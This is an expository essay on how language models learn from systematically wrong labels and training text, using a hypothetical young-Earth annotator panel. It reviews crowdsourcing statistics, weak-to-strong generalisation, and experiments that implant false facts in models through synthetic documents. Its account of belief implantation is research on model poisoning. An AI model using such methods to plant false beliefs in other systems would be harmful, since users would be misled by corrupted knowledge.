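These results allow the error rate to depend on whether a claim is true but not on what it is about. The young-Earth panel breaks this condition. A developer who knew only its overall error rate of 16% would not see that the rate is above one half for claims about the Earth's age. The formula applies to each kind of claim separately, and for these claims r is 0.7, so it gives 0.7 − 0.4q. A true claim gets the label "true" 30% of the time and a false one 70% of the time, so collecting more labels only makes the learner more confident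 in the wrong answer.

Angluin and Laird's strategy of choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements doesn't help either. The true answers disagree with 16% of the panel's labels. A rule that gives true answers on ordinary claims and young-Earth answers on the rest disagrees with 10% of the labels on ordinary claims and 30% of the others, or 12% overall. With enough labels, the strategy will nearly always choose this false rule over the true answers.

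A cleverer analysis of the same labels can't show which answer is true. If the Earth really were 6,000 years old and 30% of annotators wrongly thought it was ancient, the panel would give the same labels in the same proportions as it does in our world. Anything a developer could calculate from the labels alone would therefore be the same in both worlds.

Angluin and Laird mentioned in passing that a learner could in principle recognise reversed labels if the opposite of the true rule isn't among the rules it considers. Language models don't have this protection, because they can write like a geologist or a creationist. Training might still favour one view when both appear equally often, but there is some evidence that language models also filter out random errors better than systematic ones. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, found that a small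 model partly filtered out random errors in mathematics but not most of the consistent false rules he tried.

Theorists have also studied errors that an adversary chooses to do the most damage. According to Angluin and Laird, Michael Kearns and Ming Li showed that with such errors, for a very wide class of problems, no learner can guarantee an error rate as low as the share of corrupted examples. Sincere believers don't intend damage or choose which claims they label, but their mistakes on a single subject reinforce one another, as an adversary's would. A bound that assumes random errors therefore doesn't cover them.

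### More annotators

One remedy for unreliable annotators is to hire more of them and take a majority vote. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when this succeeds, assuming that voters are all equally likely to be right and make errors independently. If each voter's probability of being right is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter's probability is below one half, the majority's chance of being right approaches zero.

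Taking a majority vote among independent annotators makes the verdict more accurate if each is usually right, and less accurate if each is usually wrong. If the developer asks 11 annotators about an ordinary claim, and each is right 90% of the time, the majority is right about 99.97% of the time. On a claim about the Earth's age, an annotator drawn at random is right only 30% of the time. A majority of 11 is then right about 8% of the time, so the developer would do better to ask one person. With 101 annotators, the chance of a correct verdict falls below one in 50,000.

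| Annotators voting | Accuracy on ordinary claims | Accuracy on the Earth's age | Accuracy on all 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 84% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 21.6% | 89.6% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 12.6% | 91.0% |
| 11 | 99.97% | 7.8% | 90.8% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 90% |

Overall accuracy peaks at seven annotators and then declines slightly. Seven votes remove nearly all the slips, and further votes mostly remove correct answers that came from a lucky draw of annotators. Without an answer key, a developer can't see the peak, only that the verdicts become more stable as annotators are added.

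The 8% figure can describe two situations. If the developer draws 11 new people for each of 100 claims about the Earth's age, about 8 of the verdicts will be right. If the same 11 people label all 100 claims, there is about an 8% chance that most of them accept an old Earth and every verdict is right. Otherwise, every verdict is wrong. Average accuracy is the same in both situations, but in the second the model usually learns from labels that are all wrong and consistent with one another.

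Keeping annotators apart doesn't make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never meet can still make the same mistakes because they have seen the same misleading evidence, learned the same concepts or worked in the same hot room. Two believers may, for example, have read the same pamphlet as children. We can restore independence mathematically by taking the shared influence as given and considering how people vote once they have all read the pamphlet. But those people may be wrong more often than right, which would violate Condorcet's other assumption, competence. The entry calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence. The same tension applies to juries of people who judge debates between AI systems.

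Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a version of the theorem that allows for misleading circumstances. It requires voters to be better than chance by any given margin at least as often as they are worse by that margin. For example, they must be 20 points better at least as often as they are 20 points worse. Larger groups are then more accurate, but only up to a limit, which is the probability that voters are better than chance plus half the probability that they are exactly at chance. The panel doesn't meet the requirement, so its accuracy can fall as it grows. Its members are 40 points better than chance on the ordinary claims, but they are 20 points worse on a tenth of the claims and never exactly 20 points better.

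### What agreement can settle

Voting counts every annotator equally, although some are more careful than others. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to estimate each person's reliability without an answer key. They wanted to work out patients' true responses from recorded answers that might contain errors. Their model, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls "a workhorse for crowdsourcing", treats the true label of each item as unknown and gives each annotator her own error rates. It also assumes that, once the true label is fixed, annotators make mistakes independently of one another.

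The usual procedure relies on the pattern of agreement among annotators. It starts with a guess at the true labels, often the majority verdict, and estimates each annotator's error rates by comparing their labels with the guess. It then uses those rates to make a better guess that gives more weight to reliable annotators. It repeats these two steps until the answers stop changing.

To see how much agreement can reveal, code "true" as +1 and "false" as −1, and suppose that half the claims are true. Annotator A is right with probability a, and annotator B with probability b. Multiplying their two labels for a claim gives +1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the average product is

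ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) − a(1 − b) − (1 − a)b = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

If both annotators are 80% accurate, this is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If both are 20% accurate, it is (−0.6) × (−0.6), which is also 0.36. Two careful people who know the subject therefore agree with each other on 68% of claims, and so do two careful people who have it backwards. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) derives the general formula, which also covers unequal numbers of true and false claims.

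With a third annotator, C, the developer can work out nearly everything else. Suppose the average products are 0.48 for A and B, 0.16 for A and C, and 0.12 for B and C. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2a − 1)² = 0.64, so A is either 90% or 10% accurate. B and C are then 80% and 60% accurate in the first case, or 20% and 40% accurate in the second. The developer knows that A's labels carry the most information and C's the least, and she can sort the claims into two groups with some confidence, but she doesn't know which group is true.

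If we swap "true" and "false" in the answer key and replace each annotator's accuracy with 100% minus that accuracy, a statistical model of the annotators predicts the same labels. More data or more complicated statistics therefore won't settle which answer key is right. Researchers who look for truth in a language model's internal activations without using labels run into the same ambiguity.

In practice, people settle this by making an assumption about the annotators. Parisi and colleagues suggest assuming that most annotators do better than chance. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (2019) started its procedure from error rates based on the belief that most annotators label consistently, which kept it from settling on the swapped solution. These assumptions are sensible for questions about capital cities, but for the Earth's age they select the answer of whichever side has more annotators.

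Suppose 70 members of the panel are believers and 30 are not, and the developer applies Parisi and colleagues' method to the 100 claims about the Earth's age. Everyone within a camp gives the same answer to each claim, and the two camps always give opposite answers. The method separates the camps without error, then labels the believers correct because it relies on the assumption that most annotators beat chance.

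The 900 ordinary claims don't help, even though over all 1,000 claims the believers are right only 81% of the time and the others 91%. The method weights each annotator by how strongly her labels follow the main pattern of agreement across the panel. If half the claims of each kind are true, it gives each believer nearly a fifth more weight than each non-believer. This is because the ordinary claims don't distinguish the two camps, and on the disputed claims a believer agrees with more of the panel.

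Parisi and colleagues foresaw part of this problem. They studied what they called a cartel, a group of classifiers that share a target other than the truth, and showed that it adds a second, separate pattern to the table of agreements. In simulations where the cartel's target was unrelated to the truth, their method remained nearly perfect with a fifth of the classifiers in the cartel, while majority voting got noticeably worse. When the cartel grew too large, every method they tried failed. A developer can therefore learn from agreement alone that her panel contains a bloc, but not whether the bloc is right, because a bloc of believers and a bloc of geologists produce the same kind of pattern.

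To tell them apart, she needs an anchor, meaning information independent of the doubtful annotators that shows which of two opposed labellings is true. A radiometric measurement would work. So would reliable knowledge that 70 of the 100 claims are true, because the swapped answer key marks only 30 as true.

An anchor can be very small, but it has to bear on the disputed subject. Confirming the capital of Kazakhstan doesn't help the developer determine which annotators are right about the Earth's age. If she verifies claims picked at random from the 1,000, she needs 29 for a 95% chance of including at least one about the Earth's age. She needs to verify only one if she first uses the pattern of disagreement to find the claims on which the panel splits into camps, and then picks from those.

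### A small amount of trusted data

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, asked how much a small amount of trusted information could help when most of the data are bad. In their setting, a fraction α of the data points come from the source the learner is meant to learn about. The rest can be anything, including points chosen by an adversary. They observe that when α is one half, the bad data could be an exact copy of the good data shifted to a different place, and there would be no way to tell from the data which copy is real.

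However, the learner could report both. Charikar and colleagues studied learners that produce a short list of candidate answers, with a guarantee that at least one is close to the truth. Their proofs use the idea that bad data resembling the good data shift the answer only a little, while bad data that would shift it a lot look different enough for the learner to separate them into their own cluster. Only a few clusters can be as large as the good one, so the list stays short.

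A small set of verified data is then enough to identify the right candidate on the list. The number of verified points needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, because each point can rule out a large share of those remaining. For instance, if a panel is either consistently right or consistently wrong on each of 20 subjects, there are about a million possible combinations, but 20 checks, one per subject, are enough to identify the right one.

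In the young-Earth panel, each annotator's 1,000 labels form one data point, and the 30% of annotators who accept an old Earth are the good data points. With labels coded as +1 and −1, the average young-Earth believer and the average non-believer differ by 2 on each of 100 claims, which puts them √(100 × 2²) = 20 units apart. The error in Charikar and colleagues' guarantee is roughly σ/√α, where σ measures how widely the good data points scatter around their average and α is the fraction of data points that are good. Random slips make σ 0.6 here, so the error is about 1.1 before constants and logarithmic factors. The two camps are far enough apart for the list to contain an answer key close to the geologists', and one verified claim about the age of the Earth would then rule out the believers' key.

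The guarantee depends on several conditions that real panels may not meet. Somebody on the panel has to know the truth. If no annotator understands the chemistry of zircon crystals, the true answers won't be on the list, so checking can't select them. It also matters whether the same annotators are right about every subject. Suppose 30% of annotators are right about each of three disputed subjects, independently of the other two. Fewer than 3% are then right about all three, so α is ten times smaller, the list can be much longer, and the error is about three times as large.

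Another obstacle is the number of annotators needed. One of the results behind the guarantee requires at least as many good data points as there are dimensions, which here would mean 1,000 reliable annotators in a pool of more than 3,300. The proof needs that many, but a simple clustering method would probably separate two such distinct camps with far fewer people.

The list can also be too imprecise. According to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025), earlier algorithms could produce only low-accuracy lists, and a learner that used trusted data to choose from such a list inherited its error. Researchers still consider it an open question how best to combine a few trusted points with many doubtful ones. All of these methods also depend on the verified data being correct. If a believer verifies the data, they will choose the young-Earth answer key from the list.

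### Asking annotators about one another

Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a method in 2017 that needs no verified answers. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each possible answer. The method then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people gave than the group predicted on average. A minority answer can be selected if people expected even fewer to give it.

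*Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) sets out the simplest case, with two possible worlds and two possible signals about which one is real. Suppose the Earth is old in one world and young in the other, and everyone knows that 30% of people would say "old" in the first and 10% in the second, because persuasive evidence reaches few people in either. Nobody knows which world is real, and everyone starts by thinking the two equally likely. People who say "old" now think the old world more likely, and they predict that 25% of others will agree with them. People who say "young" think the young world more likely and predict that about 19% of others will say "old". The winner is the answer that gets a larger share of votes than people predicted on average. If the Earth is old, the average prediction for "old" is about 21% and the actual share is 30%, so "old" wins even though most people said "young".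 If the Earth is young, only 10% say "old", which is less than predicted, so "young" wins.

The method works because every prediction blends the shares expected in the two possible worlds, while the actual share comes from only one of them. The true answer is therefore more common than people predict. *Identifying Wisdom (of the Crowd)* (2021) recounts that Prelec, Seung and McCoy proved this for two possible worlds and some special cases. Prelec and McCoy later extended the proof to any number of worlds. The method has no anchor in the strict sense, because all its information comes from the doubtful annotators. It relies instead on the assumption that people know how common each answer would be in each world.

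The assumption requires opinions to depend on the facts at least a little. Suppose young-Earth belief rests entirely on scripture, and everyone else defers to a textbook that would say the same thing whether the Earth was old or young. Then 30% will answer "old" in either case, people who know this will predict 30%, and neither answer will be surprisingly popular. The group as a whole has to satisfy something like Nozick's sensitivity condition, which requires that its answers would be different if the truth were different, even if most of its members don't satisfy it.

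The basic method also assumes that people answer honestly. A believer who wants "young" to win can pretend to expect nearly everyone to say "old", which raises the average prediction for "old" and makes the true answer look less popular than expected.

The method can also fail with honest annotators if they misjudge who else is on the panel. Suppose the developer recruits every annotator from a single congregation but doesn't tell them this. They assume the rest of the panel are ordinary members of the public, most of whom don't think the Earth is under 10,000 years old. Annotators who believe the Earth is young predict that 60% will say "old", the rest predict 70%, and the average prediction is 63%. Only 30% actually say "old", so "young" is the surprisingly popular answer.

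## Does training on mixed true and false text favour the truth?

Statistics alone can't show which of two opposed sets of labels is true, but a language model trained on both true and false text might still favour the truth. True statements have to be consistent with one another, while mistakes can take any form, so a model that learns patterns might learn true statements more easily. If so, a model pretrained on a mixture of geology and creationism would favour geology before any annotator was involved. Experiments with small models suggest that something like this happens when the mistakes are unrelated, but mostly not when they agree with one another.

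### Right and wrong answers in equal numbers

Krestnikov tested the idea on mathematics, where nobody disputes the answers. He generated 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared in the training text twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the text, the errors were random. For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15, but a false solution might contain a mistake in the last step and end with 2x + 11. In another version, every false solution to a given type of problem followed the same wrong rule, such as multiplying only the first term in a bracket, so that 3(2x + 5) always became 6x + 5. He calls these coherent errors, and they correspond to a false belief that many people share. He then trained small language models from scratch on each version and measured how much probability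 they assigned to right and wrong solutions. The largest model had 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

Researchers usually score such a model by checking whether it rates the correct solution as more probable than one wrong solution. Random errors make that test too easy. These problems had an average of 12 possible wrong solutions each. A model with no preference for the truth, which only reproduces the frequencies in its training text, would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. If it can't tell which error goes with which problem, it would spread the other 50% over 12 wrong solutions, at about 4% each. The correct solution would then win every comparison, even though the model gives right and wrong answers equal weight overall.

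Krestnikov therefore added up the probability of every wrong solution that his error generator could produce:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong solutions).

A model that only matches frequencies scores 50% on this measure, however many forms the errors take. With random errors, the 86-million-parameter model scored 59.0%. On a second set of problems, each with either a right or a wrong solution, a model of the same size scored 59.4%. Both models favoured the truth, but only by about 9 points. The usual test put the correct solution ahead in 87.4% of pairs, which makes the preference look about four times as large.

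Smaller models scored below 50% on the main set, partly because of a flaw in the measure. Small models assign some probability to strings that never occurred in training. On a related set of arithmetic problems, a model with 3.5 million parameters trained on error-free problems still gave the correct answers only a 64% share of the probability.

It still helps for errors to be scattered if one reads only a model's answers. A model usually outputs the answer it gives the highest probability, and the true answer can rank first with less than half of the total probability if the errors are divided among many alternatives. Majority voting removes annotators' slips for the same reason. On 500 problems, Krestnikov's largest models got 52.8% right when trained with random errors and 35.5% when trained with coherent errors. In another run, with four random errors for every correct solution, the correct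 solution still received 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% it would get if probabilities matched frequencies in the training data.

### When the errors follow a rule

The models did not favour correct solutions when the false ones followed a coherent rule. The smallest model preferred the correct solution in 43.5% of pairs, and the largest in 48.8%. The share came closer to 50% when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, because shorter strings get more probability and the false solutions were slightly shorter. He found the same with ordinary prose, using Wikipedia paragraphs in which he replaced names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an even mixture of original and altered paragraphs preferred the original in 46% to 49% of new pairs.

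When the errors are coherent, models favour whichever version is more common in the training text. The table gives the smallest model's results on the pairwise test, which is fair here because each problem has only one false solution.

| Correct share of the training text | Pairs in which the model preferred the false solution |
|---|---|
| 50% | 53% |
| 40% | 72% |
| 30% | 85% |
| 20% | 90% |

These figures show how often the false solution received a higher probability than the correct one, not how high that probability was. The third row has the same proportions as the young-Earth panel on claims about the Earth's age. There is little reason to expect a model trained only on text in those proportions to favour the 30%.

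Krestnikov also trained larger models, with 418 million to about 3 billion parameters, on problems with many possible wrong answers, and varied how the wrong answers in the training text were chosen. When they were chosen at random, the models gave the correct answers between 54% and 57% of the probability. When the last digit of one of the numbers in the problem determined the error, making it predictable, that share fell to between 43% and 45%. The correct answer still received more probability than the wrong answer determined by the digit, by about 65% to 35% in a model with 474 million parameters. The rest of the probability went to other wrong answers, and the models may just have been less sure of their arithmetic.

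In the current version of the paper, Krestnikov withdraws three claims he made in the first: that models filter out a false system more strongly the more complicated it is, that they slightly favour a consistent false rule over the truth, and that the preference for truth over random errors appears in models of every size. To test the claim about complexity, he built false rules that added 1, 4, 16 or 64 different stored constants to a product. If complexity mattered, the correct answer's share should have risen with the number of constants. In the largest model it was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, respectively.

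The first rung, a rule that always adds the same constant, is an exception to Krestnikov's main finding. It is as consistent as any rule in the study, yet the correct answers scored 55.6% against it in the largest model and 62.6% in the smallest. The rule corrupts only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the working correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for why that would matter. False rules also did worse when he added steps that checked results across different kinds of problem, which may be relevant. Models then preferred the correct solution in 60% to 71% of pairs, though he has only the pairwise measure for this. We can hope for a similar effect in real text, because the claim that the Earth is young conflicts with much of physics and astronomy as well as geology. A consistent falsehood could lose to the truth because it conflicts with other text, even if nothing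 in the claim itself shows that it is false.

These results all come from one unfunded author, who used small models and mostly artificial mathematics. The models with over a billion parameters were trained on less than half of their training text, and he trained only two copies for most settings at that scale. He makes no claims about commercial models. The artificial set-up also leaves out evidence about who wrote the text, which is abundant in ordinary text.

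### Truthful and untruthful kinds of author

TruthfulQA, a set of about 800 questions that Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021, gave an early sign that language models pick up human misconceptions. Many of the questions have a popular but false answer, which the models of the time often gave. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones, as one might expect if they were learning to imitate people more closely. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues found that the trend reversed at still larger sizes. These models are long out of date, but the results raised the question of what determines whether a model trained on both a myth and its correction repeats the myth or the correction.

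Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed that models learn about kinds of author, because predicting the next word in a document is easier if the model can infer what sort of source wrote it. A health agency and a conspiracy site, for example, differ in style as well as in what they assert about vaccines. Sources that tend to be right may resemble one another, and a model can group them into what the paper calls a truthful persona. It could then give true answers on a subject by continuing the text as that kind of author would.

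Joshi and colleagues looked for evidence in Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. A simple classifier using the model's internal activations could predict, better than chance, whether an answer would be truthful before the model began answering. It was far from reliable, scoring about 65% on a measure that combines two kinds of accuracy. Since the activations came from processing the question alone, they suggest that the classifier was picking up the question's style or a false assumption in it.

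They also fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to most of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest. The questions had no facts in common, so learning that blood type doesn't affect personality couldn't help with a question about the climate. Even so, an automatic grader rated 74% of the new answers truthful, up from 39% before fine-tuning. Training on the false answers instead lowered the figure to 10%. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia questions didn't raise it above 39%, which suggests that practice at answering questions didn't cause the improvement.

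Some of this may be an artefact of the test. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer, so they also tried a separate collection of 83 misconceptions. Truthful training raised the score on these only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while untruthful training lowered it to 31%. There is therefore stronger evidence that inaccuracy spreads to new subjects than that accuracy does.

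Joshi and colleagues trained tiny models on equations from invented authors to see what kind of training text produces a truthful persona. Each operation had a correct meaning and a false one, and each author tended to use one or the other. In one version, some authors were nearly always right and others nearly always wrong. When the model was then given a new author who was right about three operations, it predicted that this author would also be right about a fourth. In another version, every author was right about some operations and wrong about others, with no common pattern. For the same new author, the model now predicted the wrong answer for the fourth operation, because the most similar author in the training text got that operation wrong. Nothing in this text connected the correct answers to one another, although it included the correct meaning of every operation.

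The young-Earth panel resembles this second version more than the first. Its believers are wrong only about deep time, so a model can't identify them by their general reliability. It could instead learn to accurately predict a more specific kind of author, one who is right about most things but thinks the Earth is young.

In the version with consistently truthful and untruthful authors, Joshi and colleagues found that the model's activations contained both the true and the false answer to an equation, whichever kind of author it was imitating. This fits the view that later training mostly selects from what a model has already learned, whether or not it selects correctly.

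The features that truthful authors share may also have little to do with truth. Truthful authors might write more formally or make fewer spelling mistakes, in which case a model would favour well-edited falsehoods too. Joshi and colleagues don't know which features their models used.

### Learning which sources to trust

A model that recognises reliable sources could also learn more from what they report. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings. The training text included definitions linking strings to people, and questions and answers about the people under their new names. Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. One tag marked definitions that always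 agreed with the answers (if a string was defined as Cleopatra, the answers described a queen), and the other marked definitions that never did.

The researchers then trained the model on new definitions, without any questions or answers to check them against. When they asked it about the newly defined people, it used the definitions tagged as reliable more often than those tagged as unreliable. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs, and it was larger in larger models. Ordinary training had changed how much the model learned from each source, although nothing in the procedure was designed to do this.

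A model could extend this trust to the one subject an annotator gets wrong. In a variation, Krasheninnikov and colleagues made the good tag reliable only 95% of the time. The model then relied more on false definitions with the good tag than on true definitions with the bad tag, even though other training text contradicted the false definitions and supported the true ones. A model that treated the young-Earth panel as one source might likewise trust it about the age of the Earth, because the panel's accuracy on subjects such as capital cities outweighed the contrary evidence.

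Reliability in this experiment also means agreement with the rest of the training text. If most of the text repeated a misconception, a source that repeated it would look more reliable than one that corrected it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings could mislead a model in this way. They used only artificial data, and they were puzzled that in one test the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag.

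### What invented facts do to a trained model

False facts are harder to implant in models that have already learned the truth about a subject, and researchers have measured how much harder. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they use one model to generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat a falsehood as fact. They then train another model on these documents as if they were ordinary text.

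Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using 40,000 such documents for each. To check whether a model believed the fact or merely repeated it, they also asked questions where the fact mattered indirectly. A model trained to accept that cakes bake at 450°F, for example, had to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They then challenged the model by telling it that its training had included something false, and by having another model argue against it over four turns.

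Plausible falsehoods mostly survived these tests. The models applied them in new tasks, defended them in debate and often failed to spot them when asked what was wrong with a passage. Giving a reasoning model more time to think made almost no difference. Falsehoods that contradicted basic knowledge were much more fragile. A model trained to accept that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used that law to solve physics problems, but it could still identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. We would expect this if a falsehood has to compete with everything else a model has learned, so the claim that the Earth is 6,000 years old would presumably be fragile too. However, a developer who tested the gravity model only with physics problems would have concluded that the false law had displaced the true one.

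Stating a falsehood in the prompt changes a model less deeply than training the model on it. Slocum and colleagues found that prompted models used the false fact in related tasks but tended to give it up when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that training a model to treat facts in a marked part of its prompt as true worked better than prompting alone. However, the resulting model still gave way to repeated objections more easily than models trained on documents about a single fact.

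Teaching a model one falsehood might also damage its knowledge of other things. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* describes fine-tuning Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters on invented facts about baking, a dwarf planet and mathematics. A classifier used the models' activations to estimate how true 40 simple statements were, including one that the Great Wall of China is in China. In the larger model, the average gap between the estimates for true and false statements fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78 after this training. Training on two sets of ordinary conversations left the gap unchanged.

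Training on a set of ordinary maths problems narrowed the gap to 0.75, about as much as training on the false facts did. Any training that takes a model far from its usual material may have this effect. Learning one falsehood could also weaken a model's distinction between truth and falsehood in general, and 40 statements are too few to separate the two explanations.

The results on related claims were also mixed. When the 8-billion-parameter model learned that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where you are, it rated claims that would follow from this as more likely. After it learned the false baking instructions, its ratings of related claims hardly changed. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* also reports that the statements with the most extreme initial ratings shifted the most, and concludes that a model's confidence does not protect its beliefs from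 change. But a rating near 0 or 1 can hardly move except towards the middle, so some of this pattern would appear whatever the training text contained. Slocum and colleagues' finding that falsehoods are fragile when they contradict basic knowledge seems the better guide, since it rests on a larger model and on what that model did in conversation.

### Warnings that a model doesn't learn

In 2026 Harry Mayne, Lev McKinney and colleagues found that language models, unlike careful readers, often don't learn that a claim is false when the text explains that it is. They invented six claims, including one that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and generated documents that reported each claim as true. They added several sentences before and after each document, saying that the story was fabricated and that nobody should believe it. They then fine-tuned a separate copy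 of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model, on the documents for each claim and asked it 50 questions about that claim.

Before this training, the model's answers supported the false claims 2.5% of the time. Training on the documents with warnings raised this to 88.6%, close to the 92.4% reached by training on the same documents without warnings. Mayne and colleagues call this negation neglect. When the researchers instead put the documents with warnings in the model's prompt, its answers supported the claims only 15.3% of the time, so it could understand the warnings.

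Repeating the warning before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim didn't work. Adding the true version of events, such as the name of the real winner, reduced support to 39.9%. Putting the denial in the same sentence as the claim, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", reduced support to 0% for one claim and 7% for another. Labelling a story as fiction, or giving it a 3% chance of being true, didn't help. With those labels, a smaller Qwen model still went from supporting the claims 12% of the time to more than 97%.

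To find out why, Mayne and colleagues trained a model on the documents together with examples of it denying the claim in conversation. The model learned to answer correctly while predicting the documents as well as before. When they continued training on the documents alone, it soon went back to asserting the claim. A model can therefore represent the claim as false and still predict the text, but training tends to move it away from that solution. The researchers don't know why.

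Readers of the research soon objected that if pretraining worked the same way, models should think Harry Potter is real, however many notes in the training text identified the books as fiction. But that text also contains a vast amount of writing that treats Harry Potter as a character throughout, whereas the fine-tuning documents repeated a single claim thousands of times with little to oppose it. A member of the team recalled an unpublished run in which half the documents asserted a claim and half denied it within the sentence that stated it. Support for the more outlandish claims fell to almost nothing. The problem may therefore be limited to text where the correction is separate from the claim and little else contradicts it.

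A developer could easily produce such text by accident. She might collect young-Earth pamphlets, add a note to each saying that geologists reject its contents, and fine-tune a model on them, hoping to teach it to recognise the error. This evidence suggests she would do better to rewrite the pamphlets so that each sentence explains what is wrong with the claim it mentions.

The finding also limits how much we can expect from personas and trust in sources. The models learned the contents of documents labelled as fabricated, even though such a label is about as clear a sign of unreliability as a text can contain. Mayne and colleagues conclude that if models do learn in pretraining to discount unreliable sources, that ability is weaker than one might expect or doesn't carry over to unfamiliar kinds of warning.

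### Text from before anyone knew the answer

In all these experiments, somebody had already written down the truth. The models might have learned it in pretraining or from half of the training text. Joshi and colleagues say that, on their hypothesis, a model couldn't generalise truthfully to a context where its training data contained no true statements. A model that only imitates kinds of author can learn at most what its best authors knew.

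One way to test this would be to train a model only on text from before a certain date and ask it about something discovered later, such as the age of the Earth. In 1897 Lord Kelvin, perhaps the most respected physicist of his time, calculated from the Earth's loss of heat that it was between 20 and 40 million years old. Two years earlier, his former assistant John Perry had pointed out that the Earth could be far older if heat moved more easily through its interior than Kelvin assumed. In the decade after Kelvin's estimate, physicists discovered that they could date rocks by radioactive decay.

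A model trained on text from before 1900 would have good reason to side with Kelvin on the age of the Earth if it relied on the reputation of its sources, because he wrote like a reliable author and was right about many other things. If it instead gave more weight to Perry's argument, and to geologists' evidence that rock layers had taken much longer to form, it would come closer to the truth than most of the physicists it had read. It could still reach 4.5 billion years only by luck, because the measurements behind that figure didn't exist yet.

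A correct answer would be hard to interpret unless the developer could rule out leaks of later knowledge. Modern editors add introductions and footnotes to old books, and a single misdated reprint could contain the answer. Fine-tuning the model to hold a conversation might also introduce later knowledge if present-day people or models wrote the example answers. A wrong answer would be ambiguous too. Far less text survives from before 1900 than a modern model trains on, so the model might give Kelvin's answer because it was not capable enough to evaluate Perry's argument. A developer could check for this by testing the model on disputes of similar difficulty that were settled by 1900, giving it only the arguments made before they were settled.

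## What does a model learn from wrong example answers and scores?

A model that has read both geology and creationism still learns from annotators which of them to repeat. Annotators who are less capable than the model may do less harm than expected, because when developers fine-tune a pretrained model on a weaker supervisor's labels, the model usually ends up more accurate than the supervisor. This is called weak-to-strong generalisation. The size of the effect depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes, and most experiments have used supervisors who lack skill or time rather than ones who believe something false.

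### Students that outperform their supervisors

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves. They used a small model in place of the people. They trained it on correct answers, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on correct labels. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

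PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy).

A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that does as well as it would have with correct labels scores 1. In a test with image classifiers, the supervisor was 56.6% accurate. The student reached 64.2% when trained on the supervisor's labels, and the same model reached 74.9% when trained on correct labels. The student therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points in the gap, a score of about 0.42.

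On 22 language tasks, the largest students, which came from the GPT-4 family, often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered anywhere from almost nothing to over 40%. They usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people would prefer. Reward models make this same prediction, so the method did worst on the task closest to preference training. These models are long out of date, but later experiments have reused the design.

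Fine-tuning rewards agreement with the labels, so with unlimited data the student would copy its supervisor exactly. Burns and colleagues suggest that the student does better than its supervisor because it already has the ability, and the labels mainly show it which task to do. In their experiments, students still copied some mistakes, since they agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. Where the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the supervisor's errors. Adding a term to the training objective that favoured the student's own confident predictions, even against the labels, raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest supervisor and the strongest student.

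### When the student copies the mistakes

Burns and colleagues also held the number of wrong labels fixed and changed which ones were wrong. When they flipped labels at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels, as the theory of random errors predicts. When they flipped the labels of the longest examples instead, the student quickly learned the error. In another test, the supervisor used a subset of the student's own features, so the student could reproduce every mistake, and it hardly improved on the supervisor.

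In the most extreme version, they added a line to each prompt that gave the supervisor's answer and asked for the student's, so the student could copy the supervisor without solving the task. The student's average PGR on the same tasks fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence term, PGR fell from about 0.8 to 0.046.

A model can predict a creationist's verdict on a claim about the distant past almost as easily as a verdict written in the prompt. Burns and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They point out that future models will probably know human behaviour well, whereas the student models in their own experiments may have learned nothing that would help them imitate a small model's mistakes.

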